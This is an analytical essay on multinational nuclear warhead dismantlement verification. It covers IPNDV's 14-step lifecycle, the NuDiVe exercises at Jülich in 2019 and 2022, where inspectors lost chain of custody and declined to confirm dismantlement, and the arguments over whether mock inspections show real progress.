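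FIIA also sees signs of disagreement within the group. In 2016 the Quad promised to produce a "model verification protocol", which would have been close to a draft of treaty procedures. By 2018 it promised only "model verification strategies". FIIA suspects that Norway and Sweden wanted the protocol and that Britain and the United States were more comfortable with the vaguer "strategies". FIIA is guessing from a small change in wording, but the guess fits its broader observation that Britain preferred discussing verification to making anything like a commitment to it.

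FIIA thought the exercise was unlikely to be repeated, mainly because of the cost, and put Britain's whole budget for this research at £2–3 million a year. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that follows disarmament, the Quad afterwards divided its work into separate studies of verification strategies and technologies.

### Who joined IPNDV, and who only watched

IPNDV was a much larger group. More than 25 countries and the European Union took part, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The foreword to Dunn's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (2017) traces the partnership to a pilot project run by NTI. The project's final report, in 2014, recommended more dialogue between countries with and without nuclear weapons, and more training for both. The US State Department and NTI launched the partnership that December, and it first met in March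 2015.

Three nuclear-weapon states, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, were active partners. According to Hiroshima for Peace, China and Russia attended the first phase only as observers and were absent from the second. Their absence is a serious limitation because Russia and the United States have by far the largest arsenals, so a treaty on deep cuts would have to work in Russian weapons plants. Russia could still reject IPNDV procedures that suited every active partner.

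The first phase lasted until November 2017 and dealt with the dismantlement of a single warhead. It had three working groups. The Netherlands and Britain co-chaired the group on the aims of monitoring, Australia and Poland co-chaired the group for on-site inspections, and Sweden and the United States led the technology group.

IPNDV's most widely used product from this phase was a diagram that divides a warhead's life from deployment to disposal into 14 steps. FIIA says the diagram came largely from a British concept. The table groups the steps and shows which of the main field exercises practised them.

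| Steps | What happens | Exercises up to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The warhead leaves its missile or aircraft, goes into storage and travels to the dismantlement site | LETTERPRESS (most of this stage) |
| 6–7 | The host stores the warhead at the site and moves it to the dismantlement area | Norway 2009; Britain 2010 (storage only) |
| 8 | Technicians take it apart | Norway 2009; US–UK 2011; NuDiVe 2019 |
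| 9–10 | The host moves the parts within the site and stores them | Norway 2009 |
| 11–12 | The parts go to another site for monitored storage | Norway 2009 |
| 13–14 | The parts go to a disposal site, and the host disposes of them | None |

The diagram assumes that the host makes a declaration at every step. It is useful because it shows where one method ends and the next has to begin. Inspectors who start at step 6, for example, depend on someone else's evidence of where the warhead came from. Britain had dropped disposal from its own research early because it thought ordinary safeguards on nuclear material already covered disposal.

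### One day on paper

Before trying anything in the field, IPNDV's working groups spent a day, 27 June 2017, discussing how a multinational team would monitor steps 6 to 10 in the first of many dismantlements. Participants were shown lists of possible instruments and procedures for each step and discussed which ones they would use. Advisers from nuclear-weapon states told them what might be allowed at a real plant.

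The organisers made several generous assumptions: the host would comply fully and cooperatively, authenticated equipment would be waiting for the inspectors under both sides' seals, every warhead and component would arrive in a closed container, and each dismantlement would take 14 working days.

The participants agreed fairly easily about tags and seals, although even these raised safety questions. An electronic seal might put energy into the weapon, and no seal could slow down a crew opening the container in an emergency. They also agreed that tags and seals meant little without a measurement. Some wanted to measure the warhead as soon as it arrived, but the plant's routine might not allow it. One participant raised the possibility of attaching the first seal much earlier, when the warhead left its missile.

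The storage building was harder to inspect. Inspectors could compare the room with its plans and put cameras on the exits and outer walls, but the participants thought secrecy would keep inspectors from examining the inner walls. Inspectors might also learn little from a radiation sweep if other nuclear work had gone on in the same room.

For the measurement, the groups defined a warhead's fissile material as more than 500 grams of either plutonium containing more than 90% plutonium-239 or uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235. Dunn reports broad agreement that suitable technologies existed in principle, and that plutonium was easier to measure. Uranium gives off much less radiation of its own, so inspectors may have to fire neutrons at the container and measure the resulting radiation. Several participants worried about doing that to a live weapon, and one technical adviser was not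 sure it would ever be acceptable.

Explosives were harder still, because the available methods might show only that a container *could* hold high explosive. Several participants suggested dropping the requirement because getting the fissile material into monitored storage matters most. Most wanted to keep it, since even weak evidence of separation is useful. The groups also never agreed on how much explosive the instruments should detect, and their definition gives the amount only as "greater than X".

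Templates attracted a lot of interest as a way to detect decoys or recover from a broken seal. But the inspectors would have to put the detector in exactly the same position every time, and the host could not rearrange the room between measurements. Weighing the containers would add a little confidence if their weights were similar, but the nuclear-weapon states worried about safety and about what a weight might reveal.

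The participants concluded that the available methods "should make possible multilaterally monitored nuclear warhead dismantlement". The European Leadership Network later restated this as a judgment that states could carry out such monitoring without violating Articles I and II of the NPT.

The participants concluded that some uncertainty was unavoidable and that confidence would have to come from many separate checks, each making up for weaknesses in the others. This works only if the checks fail for different reasons. If the host has tampered with all the instruments, four passing results are no more reassuring than one. The organisers had assumed that the host was honest and had not tampered with the instruments, so the day showed that experts could assemble a plausible plan for a host that wanted it to succeed.

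### From paper to practice

IPNDV's second phase began in early 2018 and dealt with larger questions, such as how to check a country's declaration of all its warheads. In December 2018 the partners met in London and toured RAF Honington. One working group played a table-top game about declarations, modelled on the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe. After the game, the group was unsure how to choose undeclared sites for a surprise visit and how to check a warhead that stays in its container, according to NTI's *IPNDV Experts Tackle 14 Steps of Disarmament Lifecycle, Test Theories and Methods*.

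The partners had also decided to test equipment. From 9 to 26 September 2019, 30 scientists from ten countries took their detectors to the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre in Mol. The centre had well-characterised nuclear material, which is rare, and let the teams vary its composition, mass and shielding. The teams wanted to know how well each instrument could detect nuclear material and distinguish weapons grade from civilian grade.

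Mol had strict security and real plutonium, in mixed-oxide reactor fuel, but could not provide anything shaped like a warhead. The plutonium in this fuel is diluted with uranium, while a warhead's pit is nearly pure plutonium metal, so a detector that did well at Mol would still need testing on something closer to a weapon. The teams were still analysing their data when the organisers wrote their first report, *Technology Exercise to Investigate Performance of Measurement Methods*, so it describes the campaign without ranking the instruments. In December 2019 the Canadian Nuclear Laboratories demonstrated a different approach, which uses muons (particles produced by cosmic rays) to look for nuclear material inside a container. IPNDV's *Phase II Summary Report* lists both events.

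### Behind the door at Jülich

The first field exercise under IPNDV, NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification), took place from 23 to 27 September 2019 at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. France and Germany organised it, and scientists from Jülich and the University of Hamburg designed it for the German foreign ministry. It was France's first disarmament exercise with a non-nuclear-weapon state.

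The organisers chose to concentrate on step 8, the dismantlement itself. Alexandre Quinet of the French armed forces ministry gave three reasons in an interview with Kindler, in *IPNDV Prepares for Nuclear Disarmament Verification Exercises*: the host has to break the chain of custody at this step, concerns about secrecy are greatest then, and no earlier international exercise had explored it.

The last reason is hard to accept, because British inspectors had waited outside while Norwegian hosts took the Odin apart in 2009, and American monitors had followed a dismantlement at Burghfield in 2011. NuDiVe was new mainly because it brought many countries together to work on this step.

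About 30 experts took part. *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*, a French and German account, lists 13 countries, while *Moving From Paper To Practice In Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck and colleagues, 2020) gives 11. Some of the experts played hosts from a fictional nuclear-armed state called Urania, others played inspectors, and the rest evaluated the exercise.

A mock warhead with harmless surrogate sources stood in for the weapon. Because the sources were radioactive, the exercise took place in a radiation protection area, which gave the hosts real safety rules to enforce. The teams trained for two days, then inspected for three days with working instruments. They also negotiated the terms of access.

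### How the inspectors looked for stolen plutonium

The organisers wanted to know whether inspectors could rule out diversion if they were kept out of the room while a warhead was taken apart. The inspectors therefore made their checks immediately before and after the notional dismantlement, and the organisers did not simulate the physical work itself.

Gerald Kirchner, the Hamburg physicist who led the design, told Physik Journal (2019) that the inspectors would see the results of the radiation measurements only as a traffic light. Green would mean the object was as declared, for example that it held more than 500 grams of fissile material. Red would mean a discrepancy, and yellow would mean the statistics were not good enough to decide.

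The yellow light is a useful addition to the British–Norwegian design, which showed only green or red. It lets inspectors respond to a weak signal by measuring for longer instead of suspecting an honest host.

However, inspectors cannot use a 500-gram threshold to confirm that no plutonium is missing. Suppose a warhead contains four kilograms of plutonium, and the light is green when it arrives. Behind the closed door, the host's technicians put one kilogram in the component container and hide the other three. One kilogram is still above the threshold, so the light is green for the container too. To catch this, the inspectors would have to find the missing three kilograms somewhere else.

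Most of the procedures at Jülich were therefore meant to prove that something was absent. Before the dismantlement, the inspectors needed to know that the room had no hiding places and no hidden source that could be mistaken for plutonium. During the dismantlement, someone had to check everyone who entered or left. Afterwards, the inspectors needed to confirm that no fissile material remained in the room or had left in the wrong container.

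ZNF, the Hamburg centre that Kirchner headed, has studied one weak point in this plan, the waste containers that leave a dismantlement area. Its researchers have simulated how well different kinds of shielding could hide small amounts of plutonium in them. A host would have a good excuse for sending out waste, so inspectors need detectors that can find plutonium behind shielding without revealing anything else about the contents.

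The whole exercise also lasted only five days, whereas Kirchner expected a real dismantlement to take about 14. If 20 technicians each left the room three times a day for 14 days, they would make 840 exits. If the doorway detector gave a false alarm once in every 1,000 exits on average, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 57%. The inspectors would then have to decide, without seeing the technician's work, whether the technician was stealing plutonium or the detector was wrong. A shorter exercise gives them much less practice at this.

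### What the organisers concluded

Niemeyer and colleagues concluded that NuDiVe had shown multilateral verification involving both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states to be possible. The exercise supports this if "possible" means that people from a dozen or so countries can agree on procedures and follow them while protecting a host's secrets. Universität Hamburg (2022) adds that the 2019 procedure met the nuclear powers' requirements. But France was the only nuclear power among the organisers, and neither Russia nor China took part.

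Kirchner had hoped to find out whether the procedures were practicable and free of gaps. An exercise like this is better at showing whether they are practicable, because everyone notices if inspectors cannot read a display or finish a sweep on time. A gap in the procedures may go unnoticed unless someone on the host's side is trying hard to exploit it, and the organisers had written both the scenario and the procedures they were testing.

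The participants were also unlikely to be adversaries. Every country on the longer list was an American ally, a neutral European state or the United States itself. Their experts may have disagreed about access, but none of their governments expected the other side to cheat.

The organisers appointed a separate team to criticise the exercise. Earlier programmes had mostly left this to VERTIC or to the participants. Two of the evaluators knew the subject well but already had ties to the project. Alicia Swift, from the American weapons plant Y-12, had a small advisory role in the planning before she became an evaluator. NTI, which helps to run IPNDV, reported that Corey Hinderstein, another evaluator, worked for NTI.

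The evaluators wrote an extensive report on the strengths of the exercise and how to improve it. According to ZNF, the 2019 exercise had focused on procedures and on how the participants dealt with one another. The organisers took up the evaluators' recommendations when planning a second exercise at Jülich for April 2022. They kept the scenario but changed some of the technology for detecting radiation and managing data. This time the inspectors could not confirm the dismantlement.

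## The 2022 inspection at Jülich that could not confirm dismantlement

French and German organisers again ran the second exercise at Jülich, from 4 to 8 April 2022. Its announcement, *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*, named the chain of custody as the main subject. On the fourth day the inspectors lost the chain of custody while waiting for a container to be sealed, and on the fifth they declined to confirm the dismantlement.

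Twenty-four experts took part as inspectors, hosts or evaluators. They came from the United States, France and nine countries without nuclear weapons, according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022). Two volumes from Universität Hamburg cover the week in unusual detail. *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* is the organisers' account, and *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* contains both teams' reports, an independent evaluation and the written procedures.

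### Half of Ipindovia's arsenal

The hosts played officials of "Ipindovia", a nuclear-weapon state with 1,000 warheads and a treaty obligation to cut them to 500. The visitors played inspectors from an international body with members from both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. That week they had to follow an SH-2, a 150-kiloton plutonium warhead from an air-launched cruise missile. In the scenario, technicians had already removed its explosives in another building. Californium and barium sources stood in for the plutonium and gave off roughly as much radiation as 50 grams of it.

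The 2019 exercise simulated one of the first inspections under its treaty, while the 2022 exercise simulated a later visit, after several successful dismantlements, so the two sides already had some trust in each other. In the scenario, the portal monitor, the cameras and many of the seals were still in place from the previous visit.

The organisers wanted to save time. In Universität Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), Gerald Kirchner explained that the 2019 procedure had worked but that the inspectors had needed three and a half days for one step in dismantling one warhead. At that pace, a team at a single site would need 1,750 days, or nearly five years without a break, to complete that step for Ipindovia's 500 warheads.

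### The instruments

The inspection area had a dismantlement room, a measurement room and an equipment room, all off one corridor. The portal monitor, a pair of columns with neutron and gamma detectors, stood in the corridor. Anyone leaving the dismantlement room during the work had to stand between the columns for 20 seconds. The monitor could detect 50 grams of lightly shielded plutonium. Its laptop could show sensitive readings, so the hosts had to close it when the warhead came near and rely on the alarm lights.

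A gamma camera from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency replaced much of the sweeping with hand-held detectors done in 2019. It marks where gamma rays are coming from on a picture of the room, so it can reveal a source behind a wall panel that a hand-held sweep might miss. Five video cameras, placed to film one another as well, sent their footage to a sealed terminal for the inspectors and a copy to the hosts.

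To check that the warhead was still the same object, the teams used the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), a template device from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Between inspections, the hosts keep the secret template on a small memory chip. The device digitally signs the template when it records it, and the inspectors take away the key that checks the signature. Before the next comparison, the device uses that key to test whether the hosts have altered or swapped the template. The inspectors never see the warhead's radiation signature, but they still have to trust the device.

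An electronic seal was to close the plutonium container after dismantlement. The seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time of every opening and closing. The IAEA uses the same type of seal at civilian nuclear sites.

### A fingerprint for each file

The hosts checked the inspectors' photographs and footage for secrets before releasing them. To show that nobody had altered a file in the meantime, the teams used SHA-256, a standard algorithm that turns any file into a string of 64 characters called a hash. Changing even one pixel of a photograph produces a completely different hash.

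A host compressed the files into one archive and ran the hash algorithm on it while an inspector watched. The inspector wrote down part of the hash and read it out to a colleague outside the controlled area. When the archive arrived, the inspectors could run the algorithm on it again and compare the result with the part they had recorded. They had to use the same archive, because compressing the photographs a second time gives a different hash.

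One procedure told inspectors to write down the last 12 characters, another the last six, and the manual the first 12, so inspectors who followed different pages could have seen a mismatch in an untouched file. Six characters are also too few. They allow about 17 million combinations, so a host with an ordinary computer could make small changes to a doctored file until its last six characters matched, probably in less than a minute. Twelve allow about 281 trillion, which a powerful graphics card could still work through in hours. Writing down all 64 would remove the problem, though it would be somewhat tedious.

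The teams also improvised. The inspectors asked for a picture from the gamma camera, which the procedure did not cover, so the players simply declared the camera's own computer authenticated and hashed the file on it. Later the inspectors handed the hosts a storage device of their own, and the hosts connected it to the terminal. Universität Hamburg calls this a serious breach, because nobody had checked what was on the device.

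Hashing proves that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but it cannot show that the camera was pointing at the right thing or fill gaps in the footage.

### One inspector or two

The inspectors wore full-body suits, which stopped them from carrying away traces of material on their clothes. The rooms were warm, and they soon overheated and got dizzy. They asked for a second inspector on each task, both for safety and to have a second witness if a dispute arose.

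The rules did not settle how many inspectors could work on a task, because the detailed procedures allowed two on many tasks where the "Step guide", a new checklist, allowed only one. The hosts insisted on the lower number for security reasons and offered an extra host to look after the inspector's health. The inspectors refused because a host could not back up an inspector's account against other hosts. The two sides settled on a "floating" inspector, who could watch and give an opinion but not do verification work. The inspectors understood this to mean that at least two of them would always be in the dismantlement room.

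On Wednesday, the first full day of inspection, the inspectors finished two of the three steps they had hoped to complete. Part of the delay came from a host who moved a camera without being asked while the inspectors were checking it, so they had to reposition and reseal some of the cameras.

### Thursday afternoon

On Thursday, day 4 of the exercise, the teams scanned the dismantlement room with the gamma camera and swept both it and the measurement room for neutrons. In the afternoon the warhead arrived in its container, and TRIS confirmed that it matched the earlier template. The hosts then took it into the dismantlement room and notionally disassembled it behind a closed door.

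Three containers now had to come out. The procedures called for sealing the plutonium container first, but the teams agreed to start with the empty warhead container and the one for other parts. Both passed the portal monitor without an alarm.

The hosts were then supposed to fit the electronic seal to the plutonium container before it left the dismantlement room. The inspectors say that the hosts kept them out of that room for security reasons, and that they themselves would have accepted sealing in the measurement room, which they had already swept. But the hosts believed that only the laptop running the cameras could operate the seal, and that laptop had to stay in the equipment room. The hosts proposed taking the container there, and the inspector present agreed without asking the team leader.

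Nobody had searched the equipment room for radiation sources or sealed its possible exits, because no plutonium was meant to be there. The container now stood at the back, apparently against the wall, in view of only one camera.

The inspectors reconstructed what happened next from the footage. For a time the container was unattended while the inspector and several hosts talked in the corridor. One host came in, rummaged in an equipment box and left. When everyone returned, the same host leaned over the unsealed container while the inspector was busy with the seal. At one point during the sealing, six hosts and one inspector were in the room.

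A second inspector eventually arrived, sent the surplus hosts out and had the first inspector replaced, so two inspectors were now watching the container. Then the only camera with a view of the container froze and went blank. The picture returned shortly before the container left the room.

The seal was operated from an employee's personal laptop, which the inspectors had not checked beforehand. When the laptop failed to show that the seal had closed properly, the technical staff rushed in another. The second laptop reported a closed seal, but the evaluators pointed out that the first could already have been used to tamper with the seal's software. The organisers had also forgotten to declare the replacement laptop authenticated. In a real inspection, Universität Hamburg writes, using that laptop would have irreversibly broken the chain of custody.

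The hosts then moved the container to the measurement room, where TRIS recorded a new template of its contents, and out of the building.

### Two accounts of one container

On Friday the teams repeated their sweeps and checked some of the seals. The inspectors then announced that they could not confirm the dismantlement. The evaluators thought the hosts looked surprised and the organisers disappointed.

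| Question | The hosts' report | The inspectors' report |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible for the move? | Both sides, because the hosts proposed it and the inspectors agreed | A host gave the instruction, and the inspector was also wrong to accept it |
| Did the inspectors lose sight of the container? | No, one or two always had it within eyesight | Yes, it was alone in the equipment room for a time |
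| Did the cameras cover it? | Most of the time | Its only camera was blank for over 20 minutes |
| Were too many hosts present? | The hosts alone decide how many they need | Yes, and this broke the agreed procedures |
| Could someone have diverted plutonium? | No | They could not rule it out |

The organisers say the camera failed for "a few minutes", which is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' figure. The difference matters less than it seems, because a few minutes would be enough to take something out of an open container.

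On the last question, both teams could be right, because the hosts knew what they had done and the inspectors had only the evidence. A host that had stolen plutonium would also have said that stealing it was impossible, so the inspectors could not treat the hosts' certainty as evidence.

The inspectors were strict. They wrote that even the two colleagues in the room during the blackout might have been distracted, or "perhaps coerced or bribed". If inspectors take that view of one another, no human witness can ever be enough. But they also had concerns about the period before the blackout. The container had been open and unattended for some of that time in a room nobody had searched, and the footage from then made them more suspicious.

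The inspectors also worried that the hosts might have fixed more plutonium underneath the cart. The portal monitor was expected to sound an alarm when the plutonium container went through, so it would have sounded either way. The inspectors could have checked by sending the cart through on its own, but by the time they discovered the camera failure, both the cart and the container had left the building.

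### What the evaluators found

Four evaluators, from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, watched the teams, interviewed their leaders and gave the players questionnaires. They attributed much of the trouble to inadequate preparation. In 2019 the players had met several times on the margins of IPNDV meetings to plan and divide up roles. For the 2022 inspection, the pandemic moved these planning meetings online and kept changing who could travel. The organisers had assumed that players would study the procedures on their own, but many had not studied them enough. Four of the six inspectors had little or no experience of verification, and two of the four hosts who answered the survey called themselves novices.

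The Step guide made this worse. The organisers had written it because players in 2019 found the full procedures too complicated. But a checklist suits people who already know the details, and these players often used it instead of the full procedures. Where the two documents gave different numbers of people, the teams argued over which was correct.

The evaluators thought that inspectors should always work in pairs, and that no real inspectorate would send one in alone. Communication with the team leaders was also poor. The telephone in the inspectors' office did not work at first. Later, hosts sometimes held the receiver for an inspector and sometimes passed messages on themselves. The hosts had trouble with their own walkie-talkies and often used WhatsApp instead. As a result, people inside the controlled area made decisions that their leaders learned about afterwards, including moving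 the container.

Sealing again took far too long. Nobody had told the inspectors how big the plutonium component was, so they could not judge which openings it would fit through, and they tried to seal nearly all of them. The evaluators suggested giving inspectors a general description of the object beforehand. A host might consider even its rough size sensitive, but an agreed upper or lower limit would often be enough to show that it could not fit through an air hose.

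The evaluators' most alarming finding concerned TRIS, the template device. It had arrived from the United States with so many loose screws that the Sandia staff had to put it back together, and the inspectors did not watch it continuously during the week. Someone with access to it might make it accept any number of fakes, and the evaluators warned that all future disarmament could then be a sham. A thief with access to the open container could take the plutonium from only one warhead.

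### Which faults would happen anyway

Some of these problems were specific to the exercise. Guests, observers and press staff crowded into the controlled area, work stopped so that both teams could go to lunch, and technicians wore the same red shirts as the hosts, so inspectors could not tell who was guarding them. A treaty body would not allow any of this, and its inspectors would be trained. The equipment arrived too late for a full rehearsal, which would probably have revealed that nobody had planned where the seal's laptop would be.

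The players could also practise without travelling, using a digital version of NuDiVe described in *Disarmament inspections in virtual reality* (Hebel, Kuhr and colleagues, 2022). According to ZNF's *Jahresbericht 2021 / 2022* (2022), people can take different roles in it over the internet, and it already simulates cameras, hand-held detectors and portal monitors. It would help most with learning the order of the steps, and less with learning to think clearly while wearing a hot suit.

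Other faults would also occur at a real weapons plant, where cameras and laptops fail too. The hosts will always know the building better than the inspectors and can always outnumber them, and a tired inspector will be tempted to accept a sensible-sounding suggestion from a polite host. No one can write a procedure for every surprise. The laptop problem was partly a product of the exercise, because someone forgot to declare the laptop authenticated. But a real team whose seal reader broke would also have to choose between using an unchecked spare and leaving the plutonium unsealed while it waited for a checked one.

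The Jülich exercises also show how hard it is to decide how much freedom to give the teams. The 2019 evaluators recommended more flexibility, and the organisers provided it, but the 2022 evaluators wanted stricter adherence to the procedures and a controller who could step in. A controller is sensible for training but would have been a mistake in a test of the method, because a real inspection has no neutral person to stop the container at the door. It might be better to let teams reorder harmless tasks freely, but require both leaders' consent before anyone moves an unsealed container.

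In *Nuclear arms control and disarmament verification*, slides for an October 2023 talk, Kirchner (2023) argued for simplicity. He recommended concentrating on custody, with measurements to confirm the presence of fissile material only as a backup. He also called for dedicated buildings or areas, since shared ones offer more ways to divert material. Fewer things could go wrong with this simpler approach, but a gap in custody would be more damaging because inspectors would have less other evidence to fall back on.

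### Why nobody could repair the gap

Inspectors can repeat a failed radiation sweep, or replace a damaged seal on an empty room and search the room again. But if they lose sight of an open container of plutonium, watching it afterward will not show what happened to it in the meantime. Universität Hamburg lists moving the warhead and plutonium containers, and sealing the plutonium containers, as the steps that most needed rehearsal, because repeating them can hardly correct a mistake.

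The new TRIS template could not show what had happened during the missing period. Dismantlement had changed both the object and its container, so the teams could not compare the new signature with the old one. The new template could reveal whether someone tampered with the plutonium after the measurement. If someone had already removed part of it in the equipment room, the template would have recorded only what was left.

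Friday's sweeps had a similar limit. They could detect only plutonium still in the building, so they would have missed any taken out on a cart the day before. Camera footage might have shown such a removal, but Jülich used real cameras, unlike the 2009 exercise in Norway, and the camera needed for this had failed.

The hosts hoped that the treaty's multinational body would overrule the inspectors and accept the verification. Under the dispute procedure, an unresolved issue goes into the inspection report with the hosts' comments and then to a treaty committee. The committee could decide to believe Ipindovia, perhaps with good reason after several clean inspections, but this would add no evidence about where the container's contents had been.

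New physical evidence might have helped. If the earlier dismantlements had included another SH-2, with no break in custody, and the teams had kept a template of its plutonium measured in the same type of container, they could have compared Thursday's container with that template. A match would have been a good reason to accept the dismantlement, if the comparison was sensitive enough to reveal a partial theft. Keeping a template for each type of warhead would be an easy precaution.

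### What an inconclusive verdict means

Public accounts of the 2022 inspection overstate its success and make it easy to miss that inspectors could not confirm dismantlement. ZNF's annual report presents the exercise as proof that inspectors can verify the dismantlement of a warhead while protecting secrets. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes how IPNDV members presented the two Jülich exercises at the 2022 NPT Review Conference, and quotes an American official on their success without mentioning how the second one ended. Westerich-Fellner's *Nuclear disarmament verification and the NPT* also cites the exercises as evidence that the procedures are feasible in practice. The organisers do deserve credit for publishing the documents that contradict these claims.

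The inspectors said they could not confirm the dismantlement, but they did not report evidence of a theft or accuse Ipindovia of anything. This was the accurate answer, and they gave it after a week of good cooperation, although their hosts expected a different result. An inspection that always ends in confirmation is worthless, so in this sense the system worked. The Jülich team was harder to satisfy than the inspectors in Norway in 2009, which makes its judgment more believable.

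But an inspection is meant to let an honest state prove that it has kept its promise, and Ipindovia could not. The inspectors learned of the camera failure only when they reviewed the footage, after the container and cart had gone. An alarm that sounded when a camera went blank, or a rule that nothing leaves until the inspectors have reviewed the recordings, would have given them a chance to search the room and measure the cart. The exercise also did not show that the inspectors would detect a theft, since neither team's report nor the evaluation mentions a planned one.

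A treaty's response to inconclusive verdicts matters more as they accumulate. Suppose honest accidents made one dismantlement in 20 inconclusive. Ipindovia's 500 warheads would then leave 25 unresolved cases. If each warhead contained four kilograms of plutonium, up to 100 kilograms would be in doubt. If an inconclusive verdict had no consequences, a host that wanted to steal plutonium could cause camera failures deliberately and hide them among the accidental ones. A treaty would therefore need a consequence that an honest host could accept, such as keeping the container under joint seal and giving the inspectors a second, more intrusive measurement. It would also need to require a record of camera failures, because failures that happen only when plutonium containers are open are more suspicious than random ones.

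## The argument over what mock inspections achieve

Supporters of mock inspections can argue that the 2022 exercise at Jülich exposed serious weaknesses in the method before any government had to rely on it. Critics can reply that the method failed after 15 years of rehearsals, with a cooperative host and no real warhead in the building.

### The case for practising

Supporters' best evidence is the list of faults that planners missed. People discovered only by working in real buildings that seals peel off painted walls, that the time allowed for a 75-minute visit can start running while inspectors are still in the changing room, and that nobody had decided where to put the laptop used with a seal. These faults seem obvious afterwards, and a desk study could in principle have found them, but several rounds of expert planning did not. They are also easier to fix before a treaty than after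 it, when every party would have to agree to change the rules.

Exercises also train people. The U.S. Department of Energy says that only a handful of countries had deep experience of disarmament verification in 2014, and that dozens of experts from 30 countries have since written over 60 papers through IPNDV. These figures don't measure skill, and most of the inspectors at Jülich in 2022 were still close to beginners. But a government without nuclear weapons can't judge a verification proposal if none of its own people understand the subject. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a report from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, similarly says that verification needs practical experience as well as expertise, because law and politics shape it as much as technology does.

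Norwegian participants told Tom Plant, who wrote the 2019 FIIA study of British research, that the 2010 exercise in Britain was a turning point because it convinced them that British worries about security and weapon secrets were genuine. Negotiators who believe this are less likely to treat every refusal of access as an excuse. But a state that wanted to avoid inspection would also like others to believe that its secrecy was necessary.

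Supporters can also argue that governments need to prepare early. The American and British teams needed 18 months to prepare for their 2011 exercise, even though they were allies and could share secrets. If relations between rival powers suddenly improved, negotiators might not have that long to invent a method.

### The case against

No state has yet let inspectors use these methods to confirm that it has dismantled a real warhead. The closest case was a pair of measurement campaigns that American and British specialists carried out while Britain was dismantling warheads, which Plant infers were Chevaline warheads. But the American visitors were allies doing research, and Britain had made no commitment to them that needed verifying.

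Inspectors also still have no accepted way to show that the first object they see is a warhead (the initialization problem). One conclusion of the American field test of 1967 was that inspectors would almost certainly need some design information to be confident of this, and Plant thinks that many of the test's findings remain valid. Since then, the exercises have mostly improved the chain of custody. Counting only fissile material, or taking a reference warhead from a deployed missile, would avoid part of the problem, but no exercise has shown that a nuclear-armed rival would accept either arrangement.

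Another weakness is who takes part. A 2024 working paper in the United Nations library lists IPNDV's 30 member countries. Fifteen belong to NATO, and four more (Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea) have defence treaties with the United States. The other 11 include Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Nigeria, so the membership is broader than the group that met at Jülich. But Russia, China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are still missing.

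Russia has also objected to the kind of inspection practised in these exercises. According to Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, the United States and Russia briefly discussed freezing their total numbers of warheads in 2020, and Russia called the American proposals for intrusive verification unacceptable. Supporters can fairly reply that positions change and that someone has to develop the methods in the meantime. But a method tested only among friendly states may need substantial changes before a rival will accept it.

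### Substance or performance?

Plant's criticism is about motives. In 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to be a "disarmament laboratory". Plant asks whether it became one, or only a laboratory for the *diplomacy* of disarmament. He knew the programme well, having given talks in 2016 on AWE's research and on the British–Norwegian information barrier.

Plant's first explanation is party politics. In March 2007 the Labour government asked Parliament to approve keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, and more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against it. Verification research gave the party's leaders something to offer these sceptics. Plant calls this explanation rather cynical and doesn't think it is the whole truth. He believes the ministers would have liked to disarm but decided the risk was too great.

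He also finds that Britain spent very little on the research, £2–3 million a year, which he puts at less than 0.01% of government spending on nuclear weapons. That percentage appears to be wrong. His source gives a weapons budget of just over £40 billion for ten years, or about £4 billion a year, which makes the share between 0.05% and 0.075%. He seems to have compared one year of research spending with ten years of weapons spending. The corrected share is still tiny, so the error doesn't undermine his argument.

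The choice of subjects made Plant more suspicious, because Britain was most comfortable discussing warhead dismantlement, which looked very unlikely to happen soon. Britain had no nuclear arms control obligations apart from the treaty banning nuclear tests, and nobody had verified the cuts it had made to its own arsenal. Its research had also left out the military unit that handles its existing arms control inspections. Plant concludes that Britain deserves praise for working with non-nuclear-weapon states, but that two decades of low investment had not produced a practical capability.

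Plant considers a possible defence of Britain, that building a full inspection capability might have been a waste because the country was unlikely to join an agreement soon. Britain wanted its missiles to be able to get past the defences around Moscow, and its force was already close to the smallest it thought could do so. Plant answers that a later government could think differently, and that Britain could help create the conditions for an agreement instead of waiting for others to do so.

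Another reply is that the research can be useful whatever British ministers hoped to gain from it. In 2016 the British–Norwegian project published the design documents, software and performance data for its information barrier, and other researchers have since found faults in the method. The criticism also applies mainly to Britain. Norway had no warheads, so it could hardly have been using the research to avoid giving them up. Plant warns, however, that the Nordic countries could end up providing diplomatic cover for states that do not share their aims.

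A mock inspection is weak evidence that a nuclear-weapon state is serious about disarming, because a state that never intended to disarm could easily stage one. Plant suggests more demanding steps. Britain could publish the conditions under which it would accept limits on its weapons, and it could plan for inspectors when it designs new warheads and the buildings that will handle them. Replacement warheads might stay in service into the last quarter of this century, so a building designed without inspectors in mind could make inspection harder for decades. When Plant wrote, the government had promised only to consider how its new assembly facility might make verification easier. These steps would cost money or limit a state's freedom of action, so a state that was only pretending to be serious would have more reason to avoid them.

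### Checking that no warhead is there

Some researchers would avoid the hardest problems by not measuring warheads. Podvig, of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes that inspectors instead confirm the *absence* of weapons from places where a state has promised not to keep them.

Podvig applies this to shorter-range weapons. He cites estimates that Russia has about 1,800 of them and the United States about 230, including roughly 100 in Europe. In peacetime both countries keep these weapons in storage, often at or near the bases that would use them. Under his "zero-deployed" arrangement, both countries would move the weapons to a few central stores. Inspectors would visit the old stores, including about 35 in Russia, to check that they held no weapons.

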